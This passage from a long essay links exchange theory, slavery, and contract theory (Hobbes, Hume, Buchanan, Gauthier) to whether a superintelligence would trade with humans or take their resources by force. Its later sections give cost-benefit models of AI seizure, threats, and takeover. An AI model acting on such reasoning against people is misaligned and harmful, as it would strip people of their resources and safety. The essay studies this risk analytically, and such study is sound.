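| Field hand, enslaved and driven by punishment | 90 | 50 | 40 |
| Craftsman, enslaved and driven by punishment | 40 | 50 | −10 |
| Craftsman, enslaved but rewarded for good work | 95 | 70 | 25 |
| The same craftsman, if guarding him costs another 30 | 95 | 100 | −5 |

The owner makes the most by keeping the craftsman enslaved and rewarding him, less by hiring a free craftsman, and the least by punishing an enslaved one. With these numbers, the craftsman gets an extra 20 a year for his skill but remains a slave. His skill leads to freedom only if he becomes expensive to guard, perhaps because he has to travel between customers or work out of sight.

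The historical record is mixed in a similar way. Slaves in the gold mines of the Chocó, in Colombia, won their freedom at high rates. Fenoaltea noted that these miners separated gold from river deposits, which takes more care than effort. On American plantations, owners very rarely freed slaves, and an ordinary field hand had no hope of buying his freedom. The evidence from Potosí is harder to interpret. The presence of free pick-men there shows that mine owners preferred free workers for skilled jobs, but not that a captive who learned the job became free.

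Skill could even make freedom harder to buy, because it raised a slave's market value and the law gave that value to the owner. John McDonogh, who ran a brickyard and construction business in Louisiana, let his skilled slaves buy themselves. He charged one man $600, although someone had offered him $5,000 for the man. An owner who wanted the market price would have charged over eight times as much. Fenoaltea concluded that McDonogh was acting largely out of charity.

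Being needed for skilled work therefore often improved captives' treatment and sometimes led to their release. The owner decided both, and he could take back most privileges if he found a cheaper way to get the work done.

### Which needs make force unprofitable?

Blau remarked that some benefits lose their significance under duress. How much labour loses depends on the kind of work. Coerced digging is worth nearly as much as hired digging, but coerced careful work may be worth much less than the same work done for hire. A party that cares only about its own gain will refrain from force if it would lose more through worse work, guarding and escapes than it would save on wages. This protected Leeson's rubber gatherers, because they worked in the forest, where a caravan could not easily supervise them.

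Being needed invites force when the stronger party can get most of what it wants by threats but would have to pay a high price for it in a free bargain. Russian landowners were in that position after the conquest of the Volga. The peasants' work was simple enough to supervise, and it was expensive only because they could leave. The more the landowners needed the peasants, the more reason they had to take away that freedom. Being needed would have protected the peasants only if the landowners had remained divided or had been unable to stop them from leaving.

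These protections can disappear even if the stronger party needs the workers as much as before. A better method of supervision makes careful work easier to coerce, and an agreement among employers to return runaways removes the workers' outside options. After either change, the stronger party no longer has to win the workers' consent.

People whom nobody needs are not safe either. Domar's free labourers escaped serfdom because they were too numerous for owners to profit from binding them, but their numbers also left them little power to bargain over wages. The nations of the Great Plains, whose land the settlers wanted, were worse off.

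## Where does an order that rules out force come from?

Landowners, caravans and settlers all took things from people they could have traded with, unless something deterred them from using force. In a settled country, the deterrent is mostly an order of laws, police and shared rules, which Blau listed in his table as a requirement of a supplier's power. For exchange to produce this order by itself, two parties who need each other would have to agree not to use force, even if one of them expects to win every fight.

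### Exchange before norms

Blau thought that exchange starts social life before people share any norms. Strangers begin to deal with each other because each can gain, and rules grow out of their dealings. The sociologist Alvin Gouldner had given more weight to a norm of reciprocity, the rule that people should return favours. Blau replied that this norm only reinforces what self-interest already does. A man who keeps borrowing his neighbour's tools and does nothing in return will soon find it harder to borrow them, and other neighbours will hear about it. So he has reason to return the favours even if nobody has taught him to. People learn to trust each other in much the same way, by starting with small favours that risk little.

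Later in the book, Blau wrote that without norms against force and fraud, people could not trust each other enough for exchange to regulate itself. So exchange seems to need norms that it is also supposed to produce.

We can partly reconcile the two passages because they concern different norms. People can begin trading without a rule about returning favours, but not without some protection against robbery. In the example of the tools, the neighbours punish only by withholding things such as help, trust and friendliness. These penalties work against a borrower but hardly affect someone who can walk into the shed and take the tools.

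Other conditions can protect people from force before any norm does. People who are about equally strong may trade before they agree on any rules, and so may people with little worth stealing, such as the villagers in Angola who kept their stores empty. Blau's account works in these conditions, but exchange did not create them and may even undermine them. Blau noted that people often gain superior power through competitive advantages in exchange, and can then use it to exploit others. He concluded that societies need norms against the worst kinds of exploitation, but a society that needs such norms may not have them.

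Blau illustrated the need for norms with the prisoner's dilemma. The police question two suspects separately. If neither confesses, each gets one year for a lesser offence. If both confess, each gets eight years. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other gets ten years. Whatever the other does, each does better by confessing, so two self-interested prisoners both confess and serve eight years instead of one. The psychologist Morton Deutsch ran an experiment on a similar game. When subjects could not communicate and were told to look out for themselves, 36 percent made the trusting choice. Both partners made it in only 13 percent of cases, about what we would expect if each had decided independently.

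According to Blau, only a code among criminals that forbids confessing would make it reasonable to stay silent. Such a code makes confessing less attractive through guilt and disapproval. Both prisoners gain from it because either one's confession can hurt the other. But suppose one of them has an uncle who is the judge, so that nothing his partner says can lengthen his sentence. He goes free if he confesses and gets a year if he stays silent, so he would serve a year by following the code and get no protection from it.

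### Rules that come before contracts

In *The Division of Labour in Society* (1893), the French sociologist Émile Durkheim argued that contracts depend on rules that already exist. He was criticising Herbert Spencer, who expected modern societies to hold together through private contracts. Durkheim answered that not everything in a contract is contractual. A buyer and a seller can agree on a price, but they don't decide that promises are binding, or that a signature obtained at knifepoint doesn't count. Their society has already settled these questions. On this view, the rule against force doesn't come from bargaining, because there would be no contracts without it.

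Talcott Parsons called this the problem of order in *The Structure of Social Action* (1937). If people pursue their own ends by the most efficient means, they will often use force and fraud, which leads to Hobbes's war of all against all. Hobbes's solution was for everyone to submit to a sovereign, but Parsons thought this required self-interested people to be more far-sighted than Hobbes's own account of them allowed. He believed societies avoid this war mainly because their members share values, which most learn as children.

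This describes everyday life in a settled society well. Few customers in a bakery weigh the price of a loaf against the risk of robbing the baker. But a conqueror from elsewhere has not learned the society's values, and those values may permit force against some of the people who live there. Slaveholders in the American South had courts and developed contract law for dealing with each other, and the same legal system returned runaway slaves to them. Durkheim and Parsons can explain why a party that would win every fight might still not use force, but only if it has come to share values that forbid force against the people it could defeat.

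### Peace among equals

Hobbes tried to derive peace from self-interest alone. In chapter 13 of *Leviathan* (1651), he argued that people are roughly equal by nature, because "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", by a secret plot or by joining with others. This equality leads to war, because people with similar abilities have similar hopes of getting what they want, and each has reason to strike before someone else does. But equality also makes peace attractive, because nobody can expect to dominate the others for long. People therefore do well to give up force if others will do the same, and to set up a sovereign who punishes anyone who breaks the agreement.

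Hobbes recognised that this argument depends on equality. In chapter 31, he argued that a man with irresistible power would have had no reason not to rule everyone at his own discretion. He used this to explain God's authority over people, which he thought came from God's power and not from having created them.

In Hobbes's account, the sovereign keeps the right to use force that his subjects surrender, because they make their agreement with one another and not with him. Hobbes expected a monarch to care about his subjects' prosperity because a king can't be rich if his people are poor. The same interest restrained Olson's stationary bandit. Hobbes also counted very unequal dealings as agreements. *Exchanges with and without the sword* (Meadowcroft, 2023) cites his view that defeated people make a covenant when they promise to obey in return for their lives.

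A century later, Hume directly considered the position of a much stronger party in *Of Justice*, part of his second *Enquiry* (1751). By justice he mainly meant rules about property and promises, and he argued that these rules exist only because they are useful. Nobody needs property in things as plentiful as air. After a shipwreck, survivors may seize whatever will save them. If people cared about everyone else as much as about themselves, they would not need promises. Justice is useful between these extremes, where goods are scarce but people can get enough by working, and people are selfish but can learn the advantages of fair dealing.

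Hume then added a condition about strength. He imagined rational creatures living among us who were too weak in body and mind to resist us or make us feel their resentment, however much we provoked them. He thought the "laws of humanity" would oblige us to treat them gently, but we would owe them no justice. They could not own anything, because they would keep their possessions only as long as we allowed it. Hume did not discuss whether we would need anything from them, but it would make little difference, since they would have to hand over whatever we wanted.

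Hume compared these creatures with three real groups, which fit his description to different degrees. He thought animals plainly fit it. He wrote that Europeans' superiority over American Indians had "tempted us to imagine" that the Indians fit it too, and that Europeans had thrown off the restraints of justice and even of humanity. His wording suggests that the Europeans were wrong about how powerless the Indians were. The example also casts doubt on compassion as a safeguard, because compassion failed as soon as Europeans thought they had nothing to fear.

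The third group was women. Hume wrote that men acting together are strong enough everywhere to keep women in slavery, and that in many nations they did so. But he thought women could usually break up this "confederacy" through charm and social skill. That is not very accurate as history, but the stronger party was a coalition, and many of the men in it wanted affection from particular women, which loses its value when forced. A weaker party can sometimes divide a coalition, much as Russian peasants benefited from rivalry between landowners, but it can't do this to a single strong party.

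Hume also gave a more believable account than Hobbes of how the rules began. He doubted that a war of all against all had ever existed for long, because people grow up in families and learn some rules from their parents. The rules extend to a whole society when families form one, and further when societies begin to deal with each other for mutual advantage. But in this history the rules spread because people find them useful, and a much stronger party may find no use for rules that protect people who can't resist it.

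### Bargaining from what each side can hold

The economist James Buchanan assumed that people differ in strength and asked what they would agree to. *The Limits of Liberty* (Buchanan 1975) separates the contract that first defines people's rights from the exchanges they make once they have those rights. Exchange theorists mostly study the exchanges, but Buchanan wanted to explain the contract.

In the chapter *Constitutional Contract*, two people share an island without law. Each can produce goods, guard them, or steal from the other. Eventually they reach a point where neither can do better by changing his own behaviour. Buchanan called this outcome the "natural distribution", a term he took from the economist Winston Bush. Neither person has agreed to it or has a right to anything, but each now knows roughly what he can hold. Buchanan thought the two had no basis for negotiating until they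 reached this point.

Their first agreement is to disarm. Suppose one of them, a producer, would grow 60 by his own work, and the other, a raider, would grow 40. These figures count only what is left after both have enough to live on. In the natural distribution, the producer ends up with 30 and the raider with 45, and the remaining 25 is lost to guarding and stealing. If both disarm, they have 100 to divide, so both can gain.

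But they can't just agree that each will keep what he produces, because the raider would then get 40, and he already has 45. The producer has to give him more than 5 to get him to agree, and could give almost 30 and still be better off than before. Buchanan concluded that self-interest alone doesn't guarantee people a right to keep what they make, because those who do well by stealing may demand something in return for respecting that right.

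If the difference in strength is greater, the stronger person may be able to kill the weaker one but prefer to let him work and then take what he produces. Buchanan thought the two might make something like a slave contract, in which the weaker person agrees to work for the stronger one and keeps a little more than bare subsistence. Both save the effort of fighting. Buchanan admitted that this was a "somewhat tortuous" interpretation of slavery, which he offered to show that his theory covered every case. He later wrote that slavery violates basic norms of fairness.

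The two islanders may keep their agreement without anyone to enforce it. Each would gain by breaking it if the other did not respond, but each expects the other to respond, which would return both to the natural distribution. In a large group, one person's behaviour hardly affects what the others do, so everyone is tempted to cheat. Buchanan therefore expected people to appoint an enforcer, as two boys playing marbles might appoint a referee. He recognised that there is no obvious way to restrain the enforcer.

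Buchanan's argument gives a stronger party a reason to stop fighting, because fighting uses up effort. But it has less to fear than the weaker party if the agreement breaks down, since it can go back to taking what it took before. It therefore has reason to keep its promises only while doing so is worth more to it than fighting. If it becomes stronger, it can ask for better terms.

### The masters who dismissed their guards

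In *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier (1986) rejected Buchanan's starting point. In his story of masters and slaves, the masters have to spend resources on the coercion that keeps the slaves working. Both sides could gain if the slaves promised to go on serving and the masters removed the chains and dismissed the guards. But once the guards have gone, the slaves leave. They accepted the terms only because they were coerced, so they have no reason to keep to them when the coercion ends.

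The story shows that agreements resting on force are unstable once the force is removed, but this doesn't give the masters a reason to free anyone. Suppose that a slave's work is worth 50 to his master and guarding him costs 20, so the master nets 30. If the slave kept working without guards, as the agreement requires, the master would net 45, because he would save the 20 and spend only 5 on better treatment. But the slave would leave, and the master would have to hire a free worker, which would net him 10. A master who understands Gauthier's story will therefore keep his guards and net 30.

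Gauthier concluded instead that people can rationally keep a bargain only if it starts from a position that coercion has not shaped. Under his "proviso", which he developed from Robert Nozick's reading of John Locke, nobody may better himself by worsening the situation of others. To apply it, we compare how people fare with how they would have fared if the other party had been absent. Gauthier also rejected the economist John Harsanyi's proposal that bargaining should start from the "threat point", where each side does its worst to the other.

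On the island, the producer would have 60 and the raider 40 if each lived alone. By Gauthier's condition, they should start bargaining from those amounts, and the producer owes nothing for peace. The raider needs a reason to accept this, since he gets 45 by raiding. Gauthier answered that rational people will refuse to cooperate with anyone who insists on keeping the gains from predation. If cooperation adds 20 and the two share it equally, the raider gets 50, so he has reason to stop raiding. If it adds only 6, he gets 43 and does better by continuing to raid.

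Refusing also hurts the producer, who has only 30 while the raiding lasts but could have had peace by giving up little more than 5. The raider may therefore doubt that the producer will keep refusing. Many producers who all refuse are more believable, but then the argument depends on their ability to act together.

The table shows what happens to both arguments if the raider becomes stronger, assuming that the two would still produce 100 together if they didn't fight and that the raider can't seize the gains from cooperation.

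| Raider gets by fighting | Producer is left with | Lost to fighting | Payment that would match what the raider gets by fighting (Buchanan) | Gain from cooperation that would match it without a payment (Gauthier) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 30 | 25 | 5 | 10 |
| 75 | 15 | 10 | 35 | 70 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 120 |

In the last row, the raider can take everything without losing anything, so disarming saves nothing and the producer would have to give him all 60. Like Olson's bandit, the raider might leave the producer part of his crop to keep him working, but he could take the rest whenever he liked. He would accept Gauthier's terms only if cooperation more than doubled what the two can produce. If he can also seize the gains from cooperation, no gain would be large enough to make him accept.

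Gauthier accepted this limit. He wrote that when parties are unequal, one may benefit most by coercing the other, and that his theory would then give that party no reason to refrain. His condition rules out bargains based on coercion only when the parties need each other's willing cooperation.

In a 1988 reply to Gauthier, Buchanan argued, according to Meadowcroft, that the coercion took place before the contract, in the anarchy that the contract ended. He reasoned that we can call an arrangement coercive only by comparing it with a feasible alternative, and that a slave with a powerful master nearby had no feasible independent life. This accurately describes the slave's choices, but the master had removed the alternatives, and a kidnapper could use the same argument to defend a ransom.

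Buchanan wanted changes in people's rights to have the consent of everyone whose rights they affected. Meadowcroft argues that slaves could then go free only if their owners agreed. Meadowcroft would add a right of exit to the theory, so that we could tell real agreements from coerced ones by asking whether people would stay if they could leave. This is a sensible test for coercion, and it is close to Emerson's interest in alternatives outside a relation. But a right of exit also needs someone to enforce it, because slaves who have a right to leave still can't do so if their master has guards and nobody stronger will stop him.

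### Standing that does not depend on strength

Hobbes, Buchanan and Gauthier all looked for a reason for restraint in the stronger party's own interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the philosopher Jan Narveson's summary that, on this kind of view, people would accept morality because others can harm them and because everyone can benefit from cooperating. A party that can always win has little reason to worry about harm from others. It may still benefit from cooperation, but only when it can't get the same things more easily by force.

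Kantian philosophers reject this approach. They think that reason requires us to respect persons, and that we must therefore be able to justify our principles to each person, however weak. Immanuel Kant argued that no one could become a slave by contract, because someone who gave up all his freedom would cease to be a person and would then have no duty to keep the contract. In 1990, the philosopher Allen Buchanan made a related distinction between justice as reciprocity, which we owe only to those who can contribute something, and "subject-centered" justice, which depends on what the other being is like.

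The case of an orphaned baby supports the second view. The baby can't resist, retaliate or offer anything in return, but hardly anyone thinks we may take its inheritance as long as we treat it gently. A follower of Hobbes could reply that the baby's relatives would object, or that it will grow up and might take revenge. But taking the inheritance seems just as wrong if the baby has no relatives and will not live long. If so, the wrong can't depend on anyone's ability to retaliate.

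Hume's argument is also open to an objection on its own terms. He based justice on its usefulness to the public, but found it useless in the case of the weak creatures because no inconvenience would ever result from our power over them. He must have meant no inconvenience to us, since secure property would be very useful to the creatures. *Hume on Resentment* points out that he described their position in words that seem social, such as command, obedience and possession, while denying that we and they would form a society. If the creatures belong to the public, rules of justice would be useful to it.

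Hume's defenders could answer that he was explaining how rules of justice arise, and that such rules are unlikely to arise where those with all the power gain nothing from them. This explanation is plausible, and the treatment of American Indians and slaves supports it. But it doesn't follow that it wouldn't be unjust for the strong to take what they want, since people can be owed something even if nobody can make others give it to them.

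If moral standing doesn't depend on strength, a party that can always win has as much moral reason to give up force as anyone else. But it might not act on that reason. Kant thought that any rational being could recognise the moral law and be motivated by it. Hume thought that reason alone motivates nobody, so a being without compassion could understand the whole argument and still take what it wanted. Philosophers have not settled this dispute, so a weaker party would be unwise to rely on Kant being right for its safety.

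Strong parties sometimes give up force partly for moral reasons. Many of the British campaigners against slavery had nothing to gain from abolition, and the slaves could not have defeated Britain, although their revolts made slavery more expensive to maintain. When Parliament abolished slavery in British territories in 1833, it acted against owners who had far less power than it did. Even so, Meadowcroft notes, the government compensated the owners. The people they had enslaved received nothing, so the payment went to those who had profited from force, as in Buchanan's theory.

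## Does comparative advantage give a superintelligence reason to trade with people?

A stronger party needs no moral reason to leave people alone if it gains more by trading with them. Economists often make this point about AI and support it with the theory of comparative advantage, which shows that even a producer that is better at everything gains by trading with one that is worse at everything. If this holds for a superintelligence, people might be safe just because trading with them would be profitable.

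### Why a better producer still trades

The economist David Ricardo published the standard example of comparative advantage in 1817. In England, a unit of cloth takes 100 hours of work and a unit of wine takes 120. In Portugal, the cloth takes 90 hours and the wine takes 80. Since Portugal can make both with less work, it seems to have no reason to buy either from England.

But Portugal can't spend the same hour on both goods. In the 90 hours it takes to make a unit of cloth, it could make 1.125 units of wine. England gives up 0.83 units of wine to make a unit of cloth. Because England gives up less wine, it has a comparative advantage in cloth, even though it needs more hours to make either good. Suppose England makes two units of cloth, Portugal makes two units of wine, and they swap one for one. Each country still gets one unit of each good, but England works 200 hours instead of 220,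 and Portugal works 160 instead of 170.

An AI would face the same kind of choice about its computing power. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* describes a radiologist working alongside an AI. The computing power needed for a case that takes a lot of judgement would be enough to diagnose thousands of other scans, so it makes sense to leave such cases to the radiologist. *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* also argues that people and AIs are far from perfect substitutes, so people can specialise, trade with AIs and become more productive. The argument holds even if the AI is good at every task, as long as its computing power has more valuable uses than the work it leaves to people.

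Econlib concedes that comparative advantage doesn't determine how the two sides divide the gains, and *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* concedes that people might always find work and still not earn enough to eat. In Ricardo's example, both countries gain at any price between 0.83 and 1.125 units of wine for a unit of cloth, but at 0.84 Portugal gets nearly all of the benefit.

Computing power is also easier to increase than Portugal's working hours. An AI that can build more computers can take on the radiologist's cases as well as the other scans. It then gives up only the energy and materials that the extra computers use, which people also need.

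### What Ricardo took for granted

Even at the worst price, England is no worse off than before, because its outside option is to stop trading and make its own wine. Ricardo assumed that each country owns itself and its land, and that the other will leave it alone if it refuses to trade.

Suppose that Portugal conquers England instead. The conqueror still saves 30 hours of work by having the English make cloth and the Portuguese make wine. But he also decides how much wine the English get, and he may kill those who refuse to work. An efficient division of labour benefits both sides only if both can refuse it. Ricardo's result thus depends on law and order, which Blau made a condition of a supplier's power.

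Horses show what can happen to a worker that can't refuse. For centuries, people and horses divided farm work and transport according to what each did best. But the horses never agreed to this arrangement, and they had no land of their own to return to when motor vehicles replaced them. The number of horses in the United States fell from about 20 million in the 1910s to under 5 million around 1960. Many of those alive today are kept because people enjoy riding them, which has little to do with comparative advantage.

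Ricardo also assumed that the workers on both sides would go on existing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, objected to this assumption in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. He pointed out that it isn't always profitable to feed horses enough hay to live on, and that to Europeans, the work of Native Americans was not necessarily worth more than their land. The land was worth more to settlers who wanted farms, though the work may have been worth more to fur traders.

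Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, made the same objection with two imaginary countries. Lowtechnia takes ten hours to make ten hotdogs and ten hours to make ten buns. Hightechistan takes one hour for the hotdogs and two for the buns. Both gain if Hightechistan trades its hotdogs for Lowtechnia's buns, but Hightechistan might produce even more by conquering Lowtechnia and using its land. Similarly, a human body uses about 100 watts, and Yudkowsky and Soares thought it would be very strange if a person could do more for a superintelligence with that power than the superintelligence could do for itself.

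### Selling a cookie to a billionaire

Yudkowsky wrote his essay in reply to people who expect superintelligences to leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. He imagined an AI building a Dyson shell, a structure around the Sun that captures all its light. Leaving a hole for Earth would mean giving up about 4.5 ten-billionths of that light. The same fraction of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77.18, and Arnault doesn't give $77 to everyone who asks.

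Yudkowsky compared hoping to trade for the sunlight to hoping to sell Arnault a single cookie for $77. Arnault would have to value the cookie at more than $77 and be unable to buy one for less elsewhere. In the terms of exchange theory, even if he needs a cookie, he doesn't depend on this seller for it, because he can buy one from someone else.

The comparison with Arnault has a weakness. Billionaires regularly pay workers far more than $77, because the workers sell something that billionaires can't get more cheaply. Yudkowsky wrote that it would be odd if Earth could use $77 of sunlight to produce more of what superintelligences value than a superintelligence could. He seems likely to be right, but he didn't prove it. Whether people would be more like the workers or the cookie seller depends on how productive they are compared with the AI.

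### What trade and seizure are each worth

*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, an earlier online post, illustrates the difference with hamburgers and cat videos. A person uses 10,000 joules of energy to make either one. An AI uses 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a cat video. The person can make a video and trade it for two hamburgers, which would have taken the person 20,000 joules to make. The AI uses 10 joules to make the hamburgers and gets a video that would have taken it 20 joules to make. Both gain, as Ricardo's theory predicts. But the AI could have made 500 videos with the 10,000 joules that the person used to make one.

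A calculation can illustrate this in general terms, though it isn't a forecast. Let R be the resources that people hold, such as land and energy, measured by what the AI could produce with them. Let k be people's productivity per unit of resources, in their best line of work, as a fraction of the AI's. Everything people make is then worth kR to the AI, because making the same things would take kR of its own resources. Trade can save the AI at most that much, and less if it has to give something in return.

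If the AI takes the resources and uses them itself, which replaces the people who were using them, it gains R minus the cost of force, c. Taking them is therefore more profitable when R − c is greater than kR, or:

c < (1 − k)R

The table gives some examples when R is 100.

| How productive people are compared with the AI (k) | Most that trade can save the AI | Cost of force above which trade is better |
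|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 90 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 99 |
| 0.002, as in the cat video example | 0.2 | 99.8 |

People have a comparative advantage in something in every row, but this doesn't affect the result. A high k or a high cost of force protects them. If force cost nothing, trade would be better for the AI only if k were greater than 1, meaning that people got more out of their resources than the AI could. That would be an absolute advantage, which the argument from comparative advantage was supposed not to require.

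People might not stay free even if k is above 1. The AI would have a reason to keep them working, but it could use threats instead of pay, as Russian landowners did with their serfs.

The gap is larger over a long period. The AI has to use force only once or for a short time, but it can use the resources for as long as it likes. If the resources yield R each year and the AI's discount factor is 0.95, the total value of the yield is 20R. Trade would then be the better choice only if the AI lost more than 20(1 − k)R by using force. An AI that wanted to expand quickly might value the first few years' resources most, because it could use them to build more machines.

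The AI might also try to take people's energy when it was very unlikely to succeed. According to *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, if people made a hundred videos a day and the world were to last only one day, the AI would try even with a one in 50,000 chance of success. That figure seems too low, because the AI could also lose the day's trade if it failed. Trade saves it 1,000 joules that day and success would gain it a million, so the chance of success would have to be above one in a thousand. An AI that faced no other penalty for failing would still have good reason to take such a small chance.

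These figures treat all resources alike, although people may use some resources much better than others. An AI could take the sunlight and leave people what only they can use well. The calculation also leaves out any value the AI places on people themselves. If it cares whether they live, it may give up resources for their sake, just as many people spend money on horses that do no work.

The value of k would also change over time. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that an AI wouldn't kill the people who run its power plants, since that would shut the AI down. k is very high for that work until machines can do it. But Yudkowsky and Soares expect the AI to prefer machines, because people are slow, make mistakes and could switch it off. The trade argument is therefore strongest at the beginning, when an AI still needs people to keep it running, and gets weaker as robots improve.

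### Services that nobody can seize

People who doubt that a superintelligence would trade with us often point out that we don't trade with ants. *We Don't Trade with Ants* (Grace, 2023) argues that this is not because ants have nothing to offer. They could do many things we would value, such as cleaning inside pipes, keeping other insects off crops and finding leaks behind walls. We can't get these services by force, since the most we can do is kill the ants and take their crumbs.

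Grace estimated that a colony of a million ants eats about two kilograms of food a day, or around $3 of sugar. She thought the colony could probably clean the floor of a small cafeteria for $5 a day, which is cheaper than hiring a person. In her view, this trade doesn't happen because we can't tell ants what we want or that we would pay for it, whereas an AI could tell us both.

This is a good objection to the idea that the strong never have any use for the weak. In the calculation, k is above 1 for ants in narrow pipes because people can't yet build robots as small and cheap as ants. Grace recognised that people may eventually have no such advantage over AI. But she noted that AI could become very powerful before then, so people might keep a number of special uses for a while.

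Communication would also make threats easier to use, so an AI could threaten us in a way that we can't threaten ants. One of Grace's examples of a simple deal is "go over there and we won't kill you". The ants would gain from understanding this offer, but it is a trade only in the sense in which Baldwin called a robbery a trade. Most of the services on her list would be easy to check, like the work that slave owners found simplest to supervise.

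*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* compares people to bees rather than ants. We have reason to keep bees healthy because they do something we can't easily replace. An AI might likewise protect people for the benefits they provide, or because they might be useful later. The second reason applies even if the AI has no present use for anyone, but it may not protect many people. Keeping a few thousand alive could preserve most of the AI's options for using people later, and would take far less land and energy than keeping eight billion.

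Being useful doesn't guarantee good treatment either. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people keep enormous numbers of chickens because nobody has found a cheaper way to make meat, and most of those chickens live badly.

Working with people could also take more of an AI's time and resources than their help is worth. In *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, a fable by Yudkowsky, a visiting chess master beats a town's players while editing an essay. One of them, Mr. Humman, reasons that every player has different strengths and suggests that he and the master play as a team, but the master declines. Humman may well be less bad at some parts of chess than at others, but the master would gain nothing by consulting him.

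Ricardo's example leaves out the time and effort of dealing with a partner, which could be considerable for an AI. If it thought 10,000 times as fast as a person, waiting a minute for an answer would be like a person waiting nearly a week. It would also have to explain the task and check the result. If the waiting, explaining and checking together came to more than kR, it would have no reason to trade even if people worked for nothing.

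### Is fighting more expensive than trading?

Another argument for trade doesn't depend on k. War is expensive, so even very strong countries usually buy what they want from weak ones. Some countries have no army, yet their neighbours don't invade them. An AI might similarly find it cheaper to get rich under existing laws than to overthrow them, especially if it could own property and make contracts. Thompson (2025) uses a simple economic model to argue that, under surprisingly weak conditions, a superintelligence would stop short of taking everything.

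Great differences in power don't always make trade pointless. Suppose we could offer mosquitoes a steady supply of cattle blood if they never bit anyone again. Both sides would gain, and the deal might well be cheaper than trying to kill every mosquito, which would be difficult and could damage the environment. We can't make this deal because mosquitoes can't understand it or keep to it, not because we are vastly more powerful than they are.

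But the deal would be worth making only while killing the mosquitoes cost more than supplying the blood. Suppose the blood costs 1 a year. With a discount factor of 0.95, supplying it forever would cost 20 in today's terms. If a new method could wipe out mosquitoes for 15, we would do better to use it, unless we cared about mosquitoes or the animals that eat them. Better technology wouldn't necessarily favour killing, because blood might get cheaper too. Being able to talk to the mosquitoes wouldn't determine which option cost less.

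People would also be paying mosquitoes not to bite, rather than for anything they produce. Buchanan's raider similarly demanded payment to stop stealing. People could make such a deal with an AI only if they could do it enough harm.

The cost of force also limits how much people could get in a settlement. Suppose again that their resources are worth 100 to the AI. If taking everything would cost it 5, it can get 95 by force, and it won't accept any deal that gives it less. Without trade, people could therefore keep at most 5. Trade raises this limit slightly, because the AI also gets what people make with the resources they keep. If x is the amount they keep, and they work only for the AI, the AI gets 100 − x plus kx. The most they can keep is then:

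x = c / (1 − k)

If the cost of force, c, is 5 and k is 0.1, people could keep about 5.6. The cost of fighting them accounts for 5 of this, and trade adds only about 0.6. If c were 50 instead, they could keep about 56.

A settlement can therefore be better than war for both sides and still leave too little for everyone to live on. Housing the world's population as densely as Bangladesh, with about 1,300 people per square kilometre, would take around 4 percent of all land. That counts only the farmland among the houses, and people now use far more land than that to grow food. If using force took few resources, an AI might have no selfish reason to agree to leave people that much land.

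People and AIs might also fail to reach a deal that both would prefer to fighting. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies a standard theory of war to AI with broadly human abilities and argues that two causes of war are especially likely in this case. One is poor information, since people find it hard to measure what AI systems can do or to understand how they work. The other is that neither side may be able to make a promise the other can trust.

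An AI that is still getting stronger would have particular trouble making such a promise. In the example, suppose the cost of force is 50 this year but the AI expects it to fall to 5 next year. A deal now might let people keep more than half of their resources, but in a year the AI would gain by breaking it. People would have reason to distrust the promise, and perhaps to fight while they still could.

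*Freeing Thucydides* is more optimistic. Its author expects all sides to prefer giving up force permanently to leaving the balance of power open to future challenges, if there is an agreement everyone can accept. Small agreements could then grow into larger ones quite quickly. But the author warns that building trust and checking compliance could be slow, and that one side might gain a decisive advantage in the meantime. That side would then lose by giving up force, unless the weaker side still had something to offer.

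Existing law might deter AIs from using force. If there were many AIs, each might worry that taking people's property would set a precedent that others could use against it. Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* calls it odd to imagine AI that can do everything but remains subject to human control and today's property laws. That is only a judgement of plausibility, and the fear of precedent could restrain AIs even if people no longer enforced the law.

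Still, groups of people have often protected one another's property without protecting everyone's. Slaveholders in the American South could take everything a slave produced without fearing for their own estates. AIs could likewise protect one another's property but not people's. That would be harder if AIs differed greatly in ability, because the weaker ones might then expect the stronger ones to take their property next.

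## Could need restrain a superintelligence that nobody can punish?

An AI that fears losing a war, or fears what other AIs might do to it, has reasons to respect people's property even if it doesn't need people. To isolate the effect of need, we have to imagine an AI so strong that nobody can punish it. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, makes the fullest case that even such an AI would restrain itself.

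Thompson gives his AI the traits that worry safety researchers most. It puts no weight on human welfare and wants to make as many paperclips as possible. For that it needs zinc, which people own. He then takes away people's protections one at a time:

| Situation | What people can still do | The best they can hope for from the AI |
|---|---|---|
| People can punish the AI | Take back the zinc and impose a penalty | It buys zinc |
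| Nobody can punish it, but it has rivals | Move to a rival's territory | It takes part of their zinc |
| It has no rivals, but it values the future | Produce less if it takes everything | It takes part of their zinc |
| It has only one opportunity to deal with them | Produce only what they need for themselves | It pays for zinc in advance |

### Sanctions and rivals

In the first situation, the AI either buys or steals the zinc, and people then decide whether to punish a theft. The AI earns E by buying and S by stealing without punishment, and loses P if people punish it. S is greater than E, so the AI would rather steal if it could go unpunished, but it would rather buy than be punished. People lose H if they let a theft pass, and C if they recover the zinc and punish the AI. They will punish it only if C is smaller than H. An AI that foresees punishment will buy, whatever its final goal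 is, because buying is then the best way to get zinc.

Thompson accepts that people may tolerate small thefts, as societies tolerate crimes that would cost too much to prevent. If punishing the AI costs 20, nobody gains by punishing a single theft of 15. The AI could then steal 15 repeatedly, unless people were willing to lose 5 the first time to deter later thefts.

In the second situation, punishment no longer works, but other AIs of equal strength control territory nearby. The local AI can now steal everything or "skim", which means taking little enough that people stay. Let T be what it gets in each period by skimming. If it steals, it gets S once, but people then move part of their production to a rival, and it gets only s in every later period. With a discount factor of δ, skimming for ever is worth T/(1 − δ), and stealing is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). The AI therefore skims if:

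T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives:

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

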